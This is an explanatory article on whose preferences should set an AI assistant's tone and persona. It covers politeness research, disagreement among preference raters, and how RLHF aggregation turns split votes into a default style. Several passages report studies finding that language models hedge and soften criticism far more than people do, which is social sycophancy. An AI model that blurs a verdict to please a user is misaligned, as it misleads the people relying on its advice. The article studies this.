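# Whose preferences should set an AI assistant's tone, style and persona

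## What an assistant's tone consists of and who can set it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of human writing. An answer's tone is how polite, direct, warm, formal or playful its wording is, as distinct from its content, the facts and advice it gives. Some assistants also have a persona, a consistent character with a name, a first-person voice and stable traits. People disagree about what tone an assistant should take, but companies tend to train a model towards one default, which it uses unless told otherwise, so somebody has to decide whose taste the default will follow.

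### One plan, four answers

Suppose a woman wants to sell coffee from a van outside a railway station, and asks an assistant for feedback on her business plan. The plan is weak. It assumes sales of 300 cups a day at a station with 400 daily passengers, it leaves out the fee for the pitch, and her savings would cover only two months of costs. An assistant could put these facts to her in at least four ways:

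- Politely hedged: "Thank you for sharing this, it's a lovely idea. You might perhaps want to look again at the forecast, since 300 cups from 400 passengers could prove a little optimistic. I didn't see a pitch fee in the costs, and it may be worth checking whether two months of savings would be quite enough."
- Blunt: "This won't work. Three in four passengers would have to buy a coffee every day. You forgot the pitch fee. Your money runs out after two months."
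- Playful: "Three in four passengers, every single day? You'd have to block the ticket gates. The pitch fee has missed its train, and in two months your savings will have left the station too. This one needs a new timetable."
- Impersonal report: "Forecast: 300 cups a day from 400 passengers (75%). Costs: pitch fee missing. Savings: two months of costs. Assessment: not viable in present form."

Politeness and directness vary independently. Politeness is care for the reader's feelings and freedom, and directness is how plainly the assistant states its verdict. "Thank you for sending this. I don't think the plan can work as it stands" is both polite and direct. The impersonal report is as direct as the blunt answer without being rude. Playfulness also varies independently, since jokes can accompany a kind verdict or a cruel one.

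Persona concerns who seems to be speaking. The hedged, blunt and playful answers have a human-like tone, meaning they read as if a particular person had written them. The report is an example of tool-like presentation, wording that presents the assistant as software and includes no pleasantries or claims to have feelings or opinions. One playful answer does not make a persona, because the assistant would have to show the same character again when she asks about tax the next day.

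### Face, and how softening blurs a criticism

The classic account of politeness, Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), rests on the idea of face, the public self-image that a person wants to claim. Face involves the wish to be approved of and the wish not to be imposed on. Criticism threatens the first wish and advice the second. In the hedged answer, "it's a lovely idea" addresses the coffee seller's wish for approval, while "you might perhaps want to" leaves her free to ignore the advice.

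How much softening a remark needs depends on who makes it to whom. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* (2021) sets out Brown and Levinson's formula for the threat a remark carries, W = P + D + R, where P is the hearer's power over the speaker, D is the social distance between them, and R is how serious an imposition the remark is. A student intern who tells the head of department that the head's publication list "is not rich" takes a bigger risk than the head does in saying the same to the intern. When the speaker is an AI assistant, there are no agreed values for P and D. A person who regards the assistant as software may see no relationship to protect, while someone who treats it as an adviser may feel rebuked. Two people who have the same manners towards other humans could therefore want quite different manners from an assistant.

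Softening has a price in information. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, gave 202 people short scenes in which Bob asks Ann about, say, his poem. Participants knew Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to inform Bob, to make him feel good, or both. They then chose her words: "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the poem was bad and Ann had both aims, people turned to phrases like "It wasn't terrible" more than they did when she had only one. The researchers explain such choices by giving each utterance a total value:

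$$U = \omega_{inf}U_{inf} + \omega_{soc}U_{soc} + \omega_{pres}U_{pres} - C$$

The first term measures how well the words inform the hearer, the second how good they make him feel, and the third how the speaker comes across. C is the penalty for extra words, and each ω is a weight. The first term is the logarithm of the probability the hearer assigns to the truth after hearing the words. Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts. If "terrible" leaves Bob 90% sure of that, the term is ln 0.9, about −0.1. If "wasn't terrible" leaves him only 20% sure, it is ln 0.2, about −1.6. (These percentages are invented.) Bob also cannot tell whether the poem was decent or Ann was being nice.

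When Ann had both aims, the weights that best fitted people's choices were 0.54 for self-presentation, 0.36 for informing and 0.11 for kindness. The experiment allowed only eight phrases, so the order of the weights matters more than the exact figures. This suggests that polite speakers are largely managing how they look. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits the same kind of weights to language models' answers, which lets researchers estimate how a model balances informing and pleasing.

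*Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* (Gotzner and Scontras, 2026) goes further in the same direction. Listeners tend to take "not good" to mean bad but "not bad" to mean something middling. This gap appeared when the speaker was known to care only about their own image and disappeared when the speaker was known for sparing people's feelings, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap came from consideration for the hearer. The gap also appeared with speakers who habitually denied afterwards what they had implied, but not with speakers who stood by it. Gotzner and Scontras conclude that indirect wording gives the speaker a loophole. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each experiment recruited only 60 Americans and the loophole effect just reached significance. Still, an assistant's hedges may protect its developer more than the coffee seller, since "It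 may be worth checking" is harder to hold against a company than "this won't work".

The blurring matters most when a decision depends on the answer. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) describes doctors who tell patients that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often see through this, but one who takes the word literally underestimates the risk. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011), a review of such cases, warns that politeness is especially likely to cause confusion in high-stakes situations, such as a cockpit emergency.

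Language models have tended strongly to soften what they say. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found indirect language in 87% of eight models' answers to personal questions, compared with 20% of human answers. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) found that models hedged even when praising good work, where people mostly stop hedging, so a reader could mistake real praise for faint praise. The study's evaluators still preferred the models' feedback to human feedback in 66% of trials. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain this preference from the wording, but they guess that people picked whichever answer sounded nicer. Both studies used models that are now old, and later ones may hedge less.

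### How a model gets its manner

A model acquires its manner in stages, and different people control each one. In pretraining, the developer (the company that trains the model) has it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The collection includes both consultants' memos and forum arguments, so a pretrained model could continue the coffee seller's page in any of the four manners. Engineers decide what goes into the collection. The millions of people who wrote it also influence the model's manner, though they had no say in how their writing would be used.

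Next the model learns to imitate example answers, which hired writers or an older model produce under guidelines from the developer's staff. If the examples thank every user for sharing, the model will learn to do the same.

In the next stage, a rater, a person recruited to judge answers, compares two replies to the same request and marks the better one. Many such choices together form preference data, and some developers add the choices of ordinary users. Personal taste has its most direct effect here, because one rater will pick the hedged reply about the coffee van and another will pick the blunt one, though how often this happens has to be measured. Developers usually record the choice without the reason, so if the blunt reply loses, nobody can tell whether the rater disliked its tone or doubted its advice. The raters have power at this stage, but so do the people who recruit them and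 write their instructions.

Raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score higher. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Each answer gets a single score, which is the same for everyone unless the developer supplies information about the person asking. By choosing the formula, engineers also decide how disagreement among raters affects the scores.

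Some developers also publish a specification of how their models should behave, which can guide the writers of examples, the raters and any automated graders. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models towards its specification and evaluates them against it. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from many departments approves it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", but the revision of October 29, 2026 removed most of the detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

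After a model is trained, an operator (a business that builds a product on it) can add its own instructions, which users generally do not see. For example, a bank may want formal wording, and a toy shop may want jokes and a mascot's name. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI calls operators "developers" and ranks their instructions above the user's where the two conflict. It trusts competition to prevent abuse, because it expects operators who restrict their customers too much to lose them.

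A company that runs its own chatbot is both developer and operator, and what it adds as operator may affect the tone considerably. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, through both the public chat page and the programming interface that businesses use. In every case, an online community had found the writer at fault. All four chatbots softened their criticism more often on the public page. The difference was 31 percentage points for Claude but small for DeepSeek. Hidden instructions could be responsible, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Researchers who test only the programming interface may be measuring a blunter product than the one most people use.

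The user has the least authority of everyone who can instruct the assistant, but she is often the only one who knows what she wants from a particular answer. She can set the tone by writing "be blunt". Under OpenAI's rules, as the company described them in March 2026, context alone can also change the style. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. Under the same rules, only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity.

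### One default and three questions

The default tone matters mainly because some users never state a preference. The coffee seller has only pasted in her plan, and the assistant has to answer in some tone. Even the impersonal report is a choice of tone, and many readers would find it cold. OpenAI concedes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts" and keeps them partly because they make the assistant's behaviour predictable. But if two coffee sellers submit the same plan without stating a preference, one may find a hedged answer evasive while the other finds a blunt answer insulting, and whichever answer the developer makes the default will be wrong for one of them.

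Arguments about what the default should be often mix three questions: what people like, what is good for them, and who has the authority to decide.

Raters' comparisons measure what people like, at least at the moment of reading. Zhao and Hawkins's 66% is one such measurement, and it doesn't show whether the readers understood the feedback or used it sensibly.

The coffee seller might enjoy the hedged answer, miss the verdict and lose her savings. Cheng and colleagues worry about cases like this. They found that preference data rewards replies that save the user's face, so training on what people like may produce more of them. But they also cite research in which people were more likely to take advice when it was polite, and a blunt answer does the seller no good if she stops reading at "This won't work". *FIGS* (2026) objects that Cheng and colleagues' test counts warmth itself as a fault.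 Deliberately cold replies written for the paper passed that test, but most failed a separate check on whether they gave the user appropriate validation, so softness and harm have to be measured separately.

Experiments cannot settle who has the authority to set an assistant's tone. If blunt feedback turned out to save more people from bad ventures, a developer would have a reason to make bluntness the default, but that would not entitle the developer to be blunt with a woman who has asked for gentleness. Her right to choose a gentle answer is also no evidence that she has chosen well. OpenAI's rules offer one answer to the question of authority by letting the user's cues change the assistant's style but requiring an explicit instruction to change its truthfulness. This division works only when a change in style leaves the claim unchanged. "It may be worth checking" is gentler than "your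 money runs out after two months", but it also claims less than the figures in her plan support.

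## How often evaluators disagree about style, and why

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers often choose opposite ones. The fullest count comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses each rater's individual vote from two existing preference datasets originally released with only combined results. Most of the requests in the datasets came from real users and were open-ended.

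### Counting split votes

In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. They picked the better reply or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the two replies' scores, treating one point as a slight preference and more than one as significant. They called a pair diverging if raters favoured different replies and at least one of those raters had a significant preference.

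By that test, raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, one rater significantly preferred the first reply and another significantly preferred the second. The public version of HelpSteer2 contains fewer of these conflicts because its makers removed the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put those pairs back, but models trained on the public version learned from ratings that showed less disagreement than the raters actually had.

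One dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge, so a rate of 39% does not mean that 39% of people dissent. If only 12% of people took the minority side on every pair, four raters picked at random would still split on about 40% of pairs (ignoring ties and slight preferences). The rate also rises with the number of raters per pair, so a developer who hired ten for each would find far more splits even if people's tastes were the same.

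A different measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for luck. It compares the agreement that two raters reach, $p_o$, with the agreement they would reach by chance if each gave out labels at their usual rates, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies the phrase "rather than", which recent language models overuse and which has become seven times as common in computational linguistics papers since 2019. Two of the researchers separately marked the uses that annoyed them. Of 989 legible uses, 91 annoyed the first researcher, 66 annoyed the second, and only 19 annoyed both. They gave the same verdict on 88.0% of the uses, largely because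 most uses annoyed neither of them. Two people marking at random at the same rates would have agreed on 85.4%, so kappa is (0.880 − 0.854) / (1 − 0.854), or about 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version of kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", a disagreement between opposite ends counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one step. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both below the 0.41 at which moderate agreement begins by a common rule of thumb. The experts who compared research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) barely reached that level, with an average kappa of 0.412, although any two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time.

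### What the raters split over

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then sorted 50 fresh pairs from each dataset, to see whether they would apply the categories in the same way. One pair could have several causes. Four of the categories concern style:

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | Share of diverging pairs, MultiPref | Share of diverging pairs, HelpSteer2 |
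|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail and explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |

In one dispute over verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. Raters also split because the request was ambiguous (20% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2) or because a reply contained errors that some raters may have missed or forgiven (14% and 24%). Most disputes thus had a cause that a reasonable person could defend, and Zhang and colleagues reject the usual assumption that dissenting votes are random noise. They found that standard reward models still score such pairs much as if the raters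 had agreed.

Each percentage could be off by about ten points because the samples are small, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the pairs (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). They also assigned the causes themselves, and a long reply can lose for reasons other than length.

Politeness and persona have no category, so disputes about them must fall under other categories. The hedged answer to the coffee seller has 54 words and the blunt one has 27. If raters disagreed over that pair, a researcher could reasonably record the reason as "verbosity", leaving no record of the disagreement over bluntness.

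In one published example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. One reply announced "I am a PostgreSQL server", while the other said it would pretend to be one and then showed a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues rightly class the request as ambiguous, but the disagreement is also about how to play a part. In MultiPref, another 20% of diverging pairs compare two ways of refusing or pushing back, and the choice between a soft refusal and a hard one is largely a choice of tone. HelpSteer2 had no such cases. The two datasets therefore show that style in a broad sense divides raters, but not how much of the disagreement concerns politeness, warmth or persona.

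### Whether style divides people more than content

Raters seem to agree less about style than about content, though the direct evidence is thin. In a brief human study for *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured an agreement ratio of 0.779 for content preferences and 0.641 for style preferences. For copy-editing, where people judged how useful a text was, the ratio was 0.400. These ratios aren't corrected for chance agreement, so part of the gap may come from how people spread their answers over the options.

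Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, where raters compared a model's next line in a dialogue with one written by a professional scriptwriter. Pilot participants found a five-point scale more confusing for style than for content, so the researchers cut the style scale to three levels. In the full study, all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

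One paper, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), points the other way. People rated how similar two answers were, and they were more consistent about form than about meaning. This may be because they were asked how similar the answers were rather than which they preferred. Two people can agree that one reply about the coffee van is blunter than another and still disagree about which they would want to receive. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Subasic and colleagues also asked about similarity.

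Agreement also varies by subject. The experts who compared research reports agreed more about law (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than about daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Taste has less influence on votes when readers can check an answer against facts.

### The pair, the rater or the question

Evaluators might disagree about a pair of replies because the pair is contentious, because the evaluators themselves differ, or because of how the researchers put the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate these causes. They took 720 items, each with two replies, from a dataset that Anthropic published. On separate occasions, 33 computer science students judged the items in two formats. In one, they scored a single reply from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies, picked the better one and said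 by how much. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

Evaluators mostly disagreed about different pairs when they gave single scores than when they made comparisons, which suggests that the pairs themselves were not the main source of disagreement. The correlation between an item's disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and the lists of the most disputed items overlapped by about a quarter. Yet overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons.

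Individual students were also inconsistent. The scores a student gave two replies implied the same choice as the student's direct comparison only 60% of the time. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed almost as often, at 59%. Some of the apparent disagreement between people therefore comes from how the question is asked. A rater who sees the blunt coffee-van reply alone may check whether it covers the facts, and may notice its rudeness only when comparing it with a gentler version. This also makes Zhang and colleagues' two rates harder to compare, since the MultiPref raters compared replies directly and the HelpSteer2 raters scored each one.

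Half of the 720 items tested whether a reply was harmless, so the study cannot isolate disputes about style. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the same items, and the models tended to agree with one another more than the students did. The researchers suspect this reflects bias and a lack of diversity. A developer who replaced human raters with models would therefore see less disagreement, even though users would still disagree as much as before.

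### Manners across languages and within one

Some of the disagreement follows differences in language and upbringing. In Brown and Levinson's formula, people from two societies may assign different values to the same social distance or imposition, and so expect different amounts of softening. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) studied English–Japanese translation by language models, using messages coded by hand for formality, directness and softening words. Its coding scheme treats these as features that every language has but each culture expresses in its own way. Zhang and colleagues' categories don't make these distinctions. Applying a similar scheme to preference data could show how many split votes are about manners.

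Direct comparisons of what people from different cultures want from a model are still small. *PragAlign* (2026) describes a system that suggests replies in Chinese and Japanese. Judgments in the two languages agreed in five of ten matched cases, which suggests that the norms differ somewhere, but ten cases are too few to show how often. In Chinese, the system's suggestions ranked significantly better than those of two rival methods. In Japanese, its suggestions came first most often, but the overall differences were not significant.

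*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) has a broader scope, but it varies the user's politeness rather than the model's. In English, the model's answers scored 8–15% higher for quality after a polite conversation than after an impolite one. Wording that avoids imposing worked best in Hindi, and assertive wording worked best in Spanish. Models have evidently learned some language-specific norms of politeness. The experiment did not test whether Hindi speakers want the same deference from the assistant.

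Speakers of the same language can also disagree completely. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek et al., 2026) collected 29,214 ratings of the cultural appropriateness of six models' answers to sensitive Arabic questions. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 and had to explain each score in writing. Their scores were within one point of each other on 74% of answers. But the 50 most disputed answers each received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost every case both raters gave a coherent reason. Usually one wanted the answer to take an explicit Arab-Islamic stance and the other wanted an even-handed account.

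That dispute is as much about the values an answer should express as about its style. The raters also came from five countries, including Egypt and Qatar, so some of the disagreements may be regional. A developer could not resolve them by choosing one default for Arabic. A neutral default would not help either, because some raters considered neutrality a fault. Excessive neutrality was the reason for 18% of the low scores that raters gave Google's Gemini 3.1.

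Altinisik and colleagues then trained a scoring model on the ratings and used it to test instructions. A generic instruction to be helpful and objective lowered the average score of Allam-7B, a model built for Arabic, from 3.47 to 2.79, even though an engineer might see no cultural content in that instruction. A single sentence asking for answers in keeping with Arabic values raised Gemini's score from 3.92 to 4.57.

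### Whether the labels are preferences at all

All these counts assume that a rater's label records a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often does not. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and judgment, which found that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and often form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. If raters behave like this, a split vote about tone may reflect momentary reactions, and a developer who tries to satisfy both sides would be responding to random variation rather than stable preferences.

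Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scoring in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies. They found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of them. One rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

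The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the exchange was exactly the same and the score had moved by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real preference to report. The 44 cases include only people who had changed their scores, so the figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The researchers also based the classification on content, assuming that a routine greeting gives nobody grounds for a preference. This assumption is doubtful for tone, because "Hi there!" is almost pure tone and a person who wants tool-like presentation could sincerely dislike it every time. The rater who gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 evidently had no settled view, but another rater might have one.

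The paper also reports that the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts when the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters. These verdicts came from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, so the figure is not an estimate of how many style labels are unreliable. The flipped verdicts are also not necessarily better. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100 on average, so removing inconsistent people also removes the more permissive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

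A small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is more relevant to style, because participants chose the reply they would prefer to receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated strong preferences more often (73.9%) than slight ones (58.6%), which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to leave out disputes where every preference was slight.

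This result means that a split vote alone cannot show that the voters want different things. If a person fails to repeat her own choice about a third of the time, two people with identical tastes would disagree about as often. The experts who compared research reports disagreed no more than that, on 29% of pairs. The comparison is loose, because the two tasks were different and ten people is a very small sample.

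To tell whether raters differ from each other more than from themselves, researchers need the same people to judge the same items twice. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this by repeating some items in the list of "rather than" sentences. The two raters gave the same label again 76% and 84% of the time, and matched each other 73.6% of the time. The gap looks narrow because both accepted most of the sentences. On the sentences that annoyed at least one of them, the raters agreed with each other far less than either agreed with their own earlier labels.

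The pattern of their complaints also suggests that the disagreement wasn't just a matter of mood. Only 29% of what annoyed the second rater also annoyed the first, whereas all of it should have if the second had simply been harder to annoy. The first rater objected more often to sentences that opened with "Rather than", and the second to contrasts between two adjectives. There were only two raters, both authors who expected recent papers to irritate them, and they were reading academic prose. Still, this is evidence that people can have steady and different tastes in small matters of phrasing.

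A rater can give the same answer on every retest and still be interpreting the question differently from other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. They recommend rewriting the question in such cases and reserving personalised models for people whose values really differ. That may be sound advice for judgments about facts or harm. Differences in interpretation are harder to separate from differences in values when raters judge tone, because a rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may be revealing what she wants from an assistant.

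Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, have the opposite worry, that developers will mistake real disagreement for noise and delete it. They distinguish errors, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, from legitimate variation, and argue that datasets should preserve this variation for its own sake, even where it doesn't improve a model's performance. Their argument is moral, and their evidence about preference data comes largely from Zhang and colleagues.

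Their main practical request is that developers publish each rater's votes, as HelpSteer2's developers eventually did after first releasing only averages. Individual votes show that a minority exists, but checking whether its members would vote the same way next week also requires giving them some of the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used preference datasets have no repeated items, and suggest that even a small set would help.

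## What training does with a split vote

Suppose 60% of raters choose a warm reply to the coffee seller, 40% choose a blunt one, and each rater would make the same choice next week. After standard training on these votes, the assistant may give the blunt reply 40% of the time or almost never. The outcome depends partly on a setting that engineers use to keep training under control, and that setting has no obvious connection with tone.

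### From votes to scores

The usual formula for turning votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the votes as well as possible. With a single pair, the fit can be exact. The predicted odds of a warm win are $e^{r_{warm} - r_{blunt}}$, and the odds in the votes are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the warm reply leads by ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

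A 60–40 vote for warmer replies could come from two different populations. Everyone might lean slightly towards warmth and pick the warm reply 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always want warmth and 40% never want it. A single default would suit the first population well enough but fail 40% of the second. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but isn't available to the reward model, which in this case is who cast the vote.

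### From scores to answers

The next stage, which pushes the assistant towards higher scores, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If nothing held this training back, the assistant would always give the top-scoring answer. A 51–49 split would be enough to eliminate the minority's reply, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, which is the assistant as it was after imitating example answers. Training maximises

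$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π gives the trained model's probability for each answer and π₀ the starting model's. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers, that gives

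$$\frac{\pi(\text{warm})}{\pi(\text{blunt})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{warm})}{\pi_0(\text{blunt})} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives the two replies equally often, the trained odds of the warm reply are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1 the warm reply appears 60% of the time, matching the votes. With the same votes, it appears 69% of the time at β = 0.5 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1, where the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

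The starting model matters just as much. Suppose the people who wrote the example answers liked warmth, so the starting model gives the warm reply four times as often as the blunt one. At β = 1, the trained odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the warm reply appears 86% of the time. If the writers had favoured bluntness by the same margin, the warm reply would appear only 27% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues show that, even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, the trained model reproduces the split in the votes only if β is 1 and the starting model is neutral.

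In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the starting model never gives one of the replies, and no number of votes for that reply can make the trained model give it. In tests on pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often gave one reply nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. So the writers of the examples can have more influence on the final tone than the raters do.

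### Votes do not record strength

A vote shows which reply a rater prefers, but not how much the difference matters to her. Suppose getting the warm reply instead of the blunt one is worth +1 to each person in the 60% and −3 to each person in the 40%, who find it patronising. The warm reply wins the vote by 60 to 40, but its average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so people would be better off overall with the blunt reply.

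Votes can carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people don't always vote for the reply they prefer. If each person votes as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, those with a mild preference will often pick the reply they like less. The 60% would then choose the warm reply 73% of the time, the 40% would choose the blunt one 95% of the time, and the warm reply would lose with 46% of the votes. But each vote counts only once, however strongly the person feels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two responses (1 against 0.5) and the other 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The second response is worse on average, at −0.1 against 0.5, yet it would receive 56% of the votes.

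Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about content, in which a chatbot advises students on college admissions and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so their votes train the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the few who needed the grant lose a great deal. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who weighted votes on tone by strength would give the most influence to whoever reported the greatest offence.

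Raters can state how strongly they feel, as they did for MultiPref, but the standard formula doesn't use that information. It is also hard to know whether one rater's "significantly better" means as much as another's.

### A hidden Borda count

With three or more replies, standard training may not even follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks replies by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. Each reply's score is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another reply.

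Suppose 60% of raters rank the hedged reply to the coffee seller first, the blunt one second and the playful one last, while the other 40% rank the blunt one first, the playful one second and the hedged one last.

| Reply | Preferred to hedged | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to playful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blunt | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Playful | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

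Most raters prefer the hedged reply to each of the others, but the blunt reply has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to the playful one. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes put the blunt reply about 0.31 ahead of the hedged one. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer the blunt reply to the hedged one, but only 40% do.

If the engineers had left out the playful reply, the hedged one would have won. It would also win if playful replies made up less than a fifth of those the raters saw, with the rest divided equally between hedged and blunt. So the default tone can depend on which losing answers are in the data. Shirali and colleagues checked how often this can happen using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each possible answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons.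 The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer could change for 136. The study used survey answers, but the same arithmetic applies to chatbot replies.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If the people who like the hedged reply claimed to prefer the playful reply to the blunt one, the blunt reply's average would fall from 70% to 40% and the hedged reply would win. A rater would have to know about the rule to exploit it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling among the weaknesses of preference training. It adds that a large group can also suffer if averaging dilutes a style its members strongly prefer.

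Sometimes the winner is an answer nobody strongly wants. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average benefit, but medium ones win the Borda count. An assistant could become lukewarm in the same way.

How much of this happens in real training is uncertain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that RLHF follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited votes on every pair, but many real datasets have only one vote per pair. The example with three replies therefore shows only what can go wrong.

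In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the standard reward model as the tastes of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's votes, and ask how bad the results could be for users on average. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average satisfaction a given method achieves. Distortion depends on *k*, a number for how reliably people vote for what they prefer. When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly *k*/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about *k* without the penalty for departing from the starting model, and can grow exponentially with *k* when the penalty is included.

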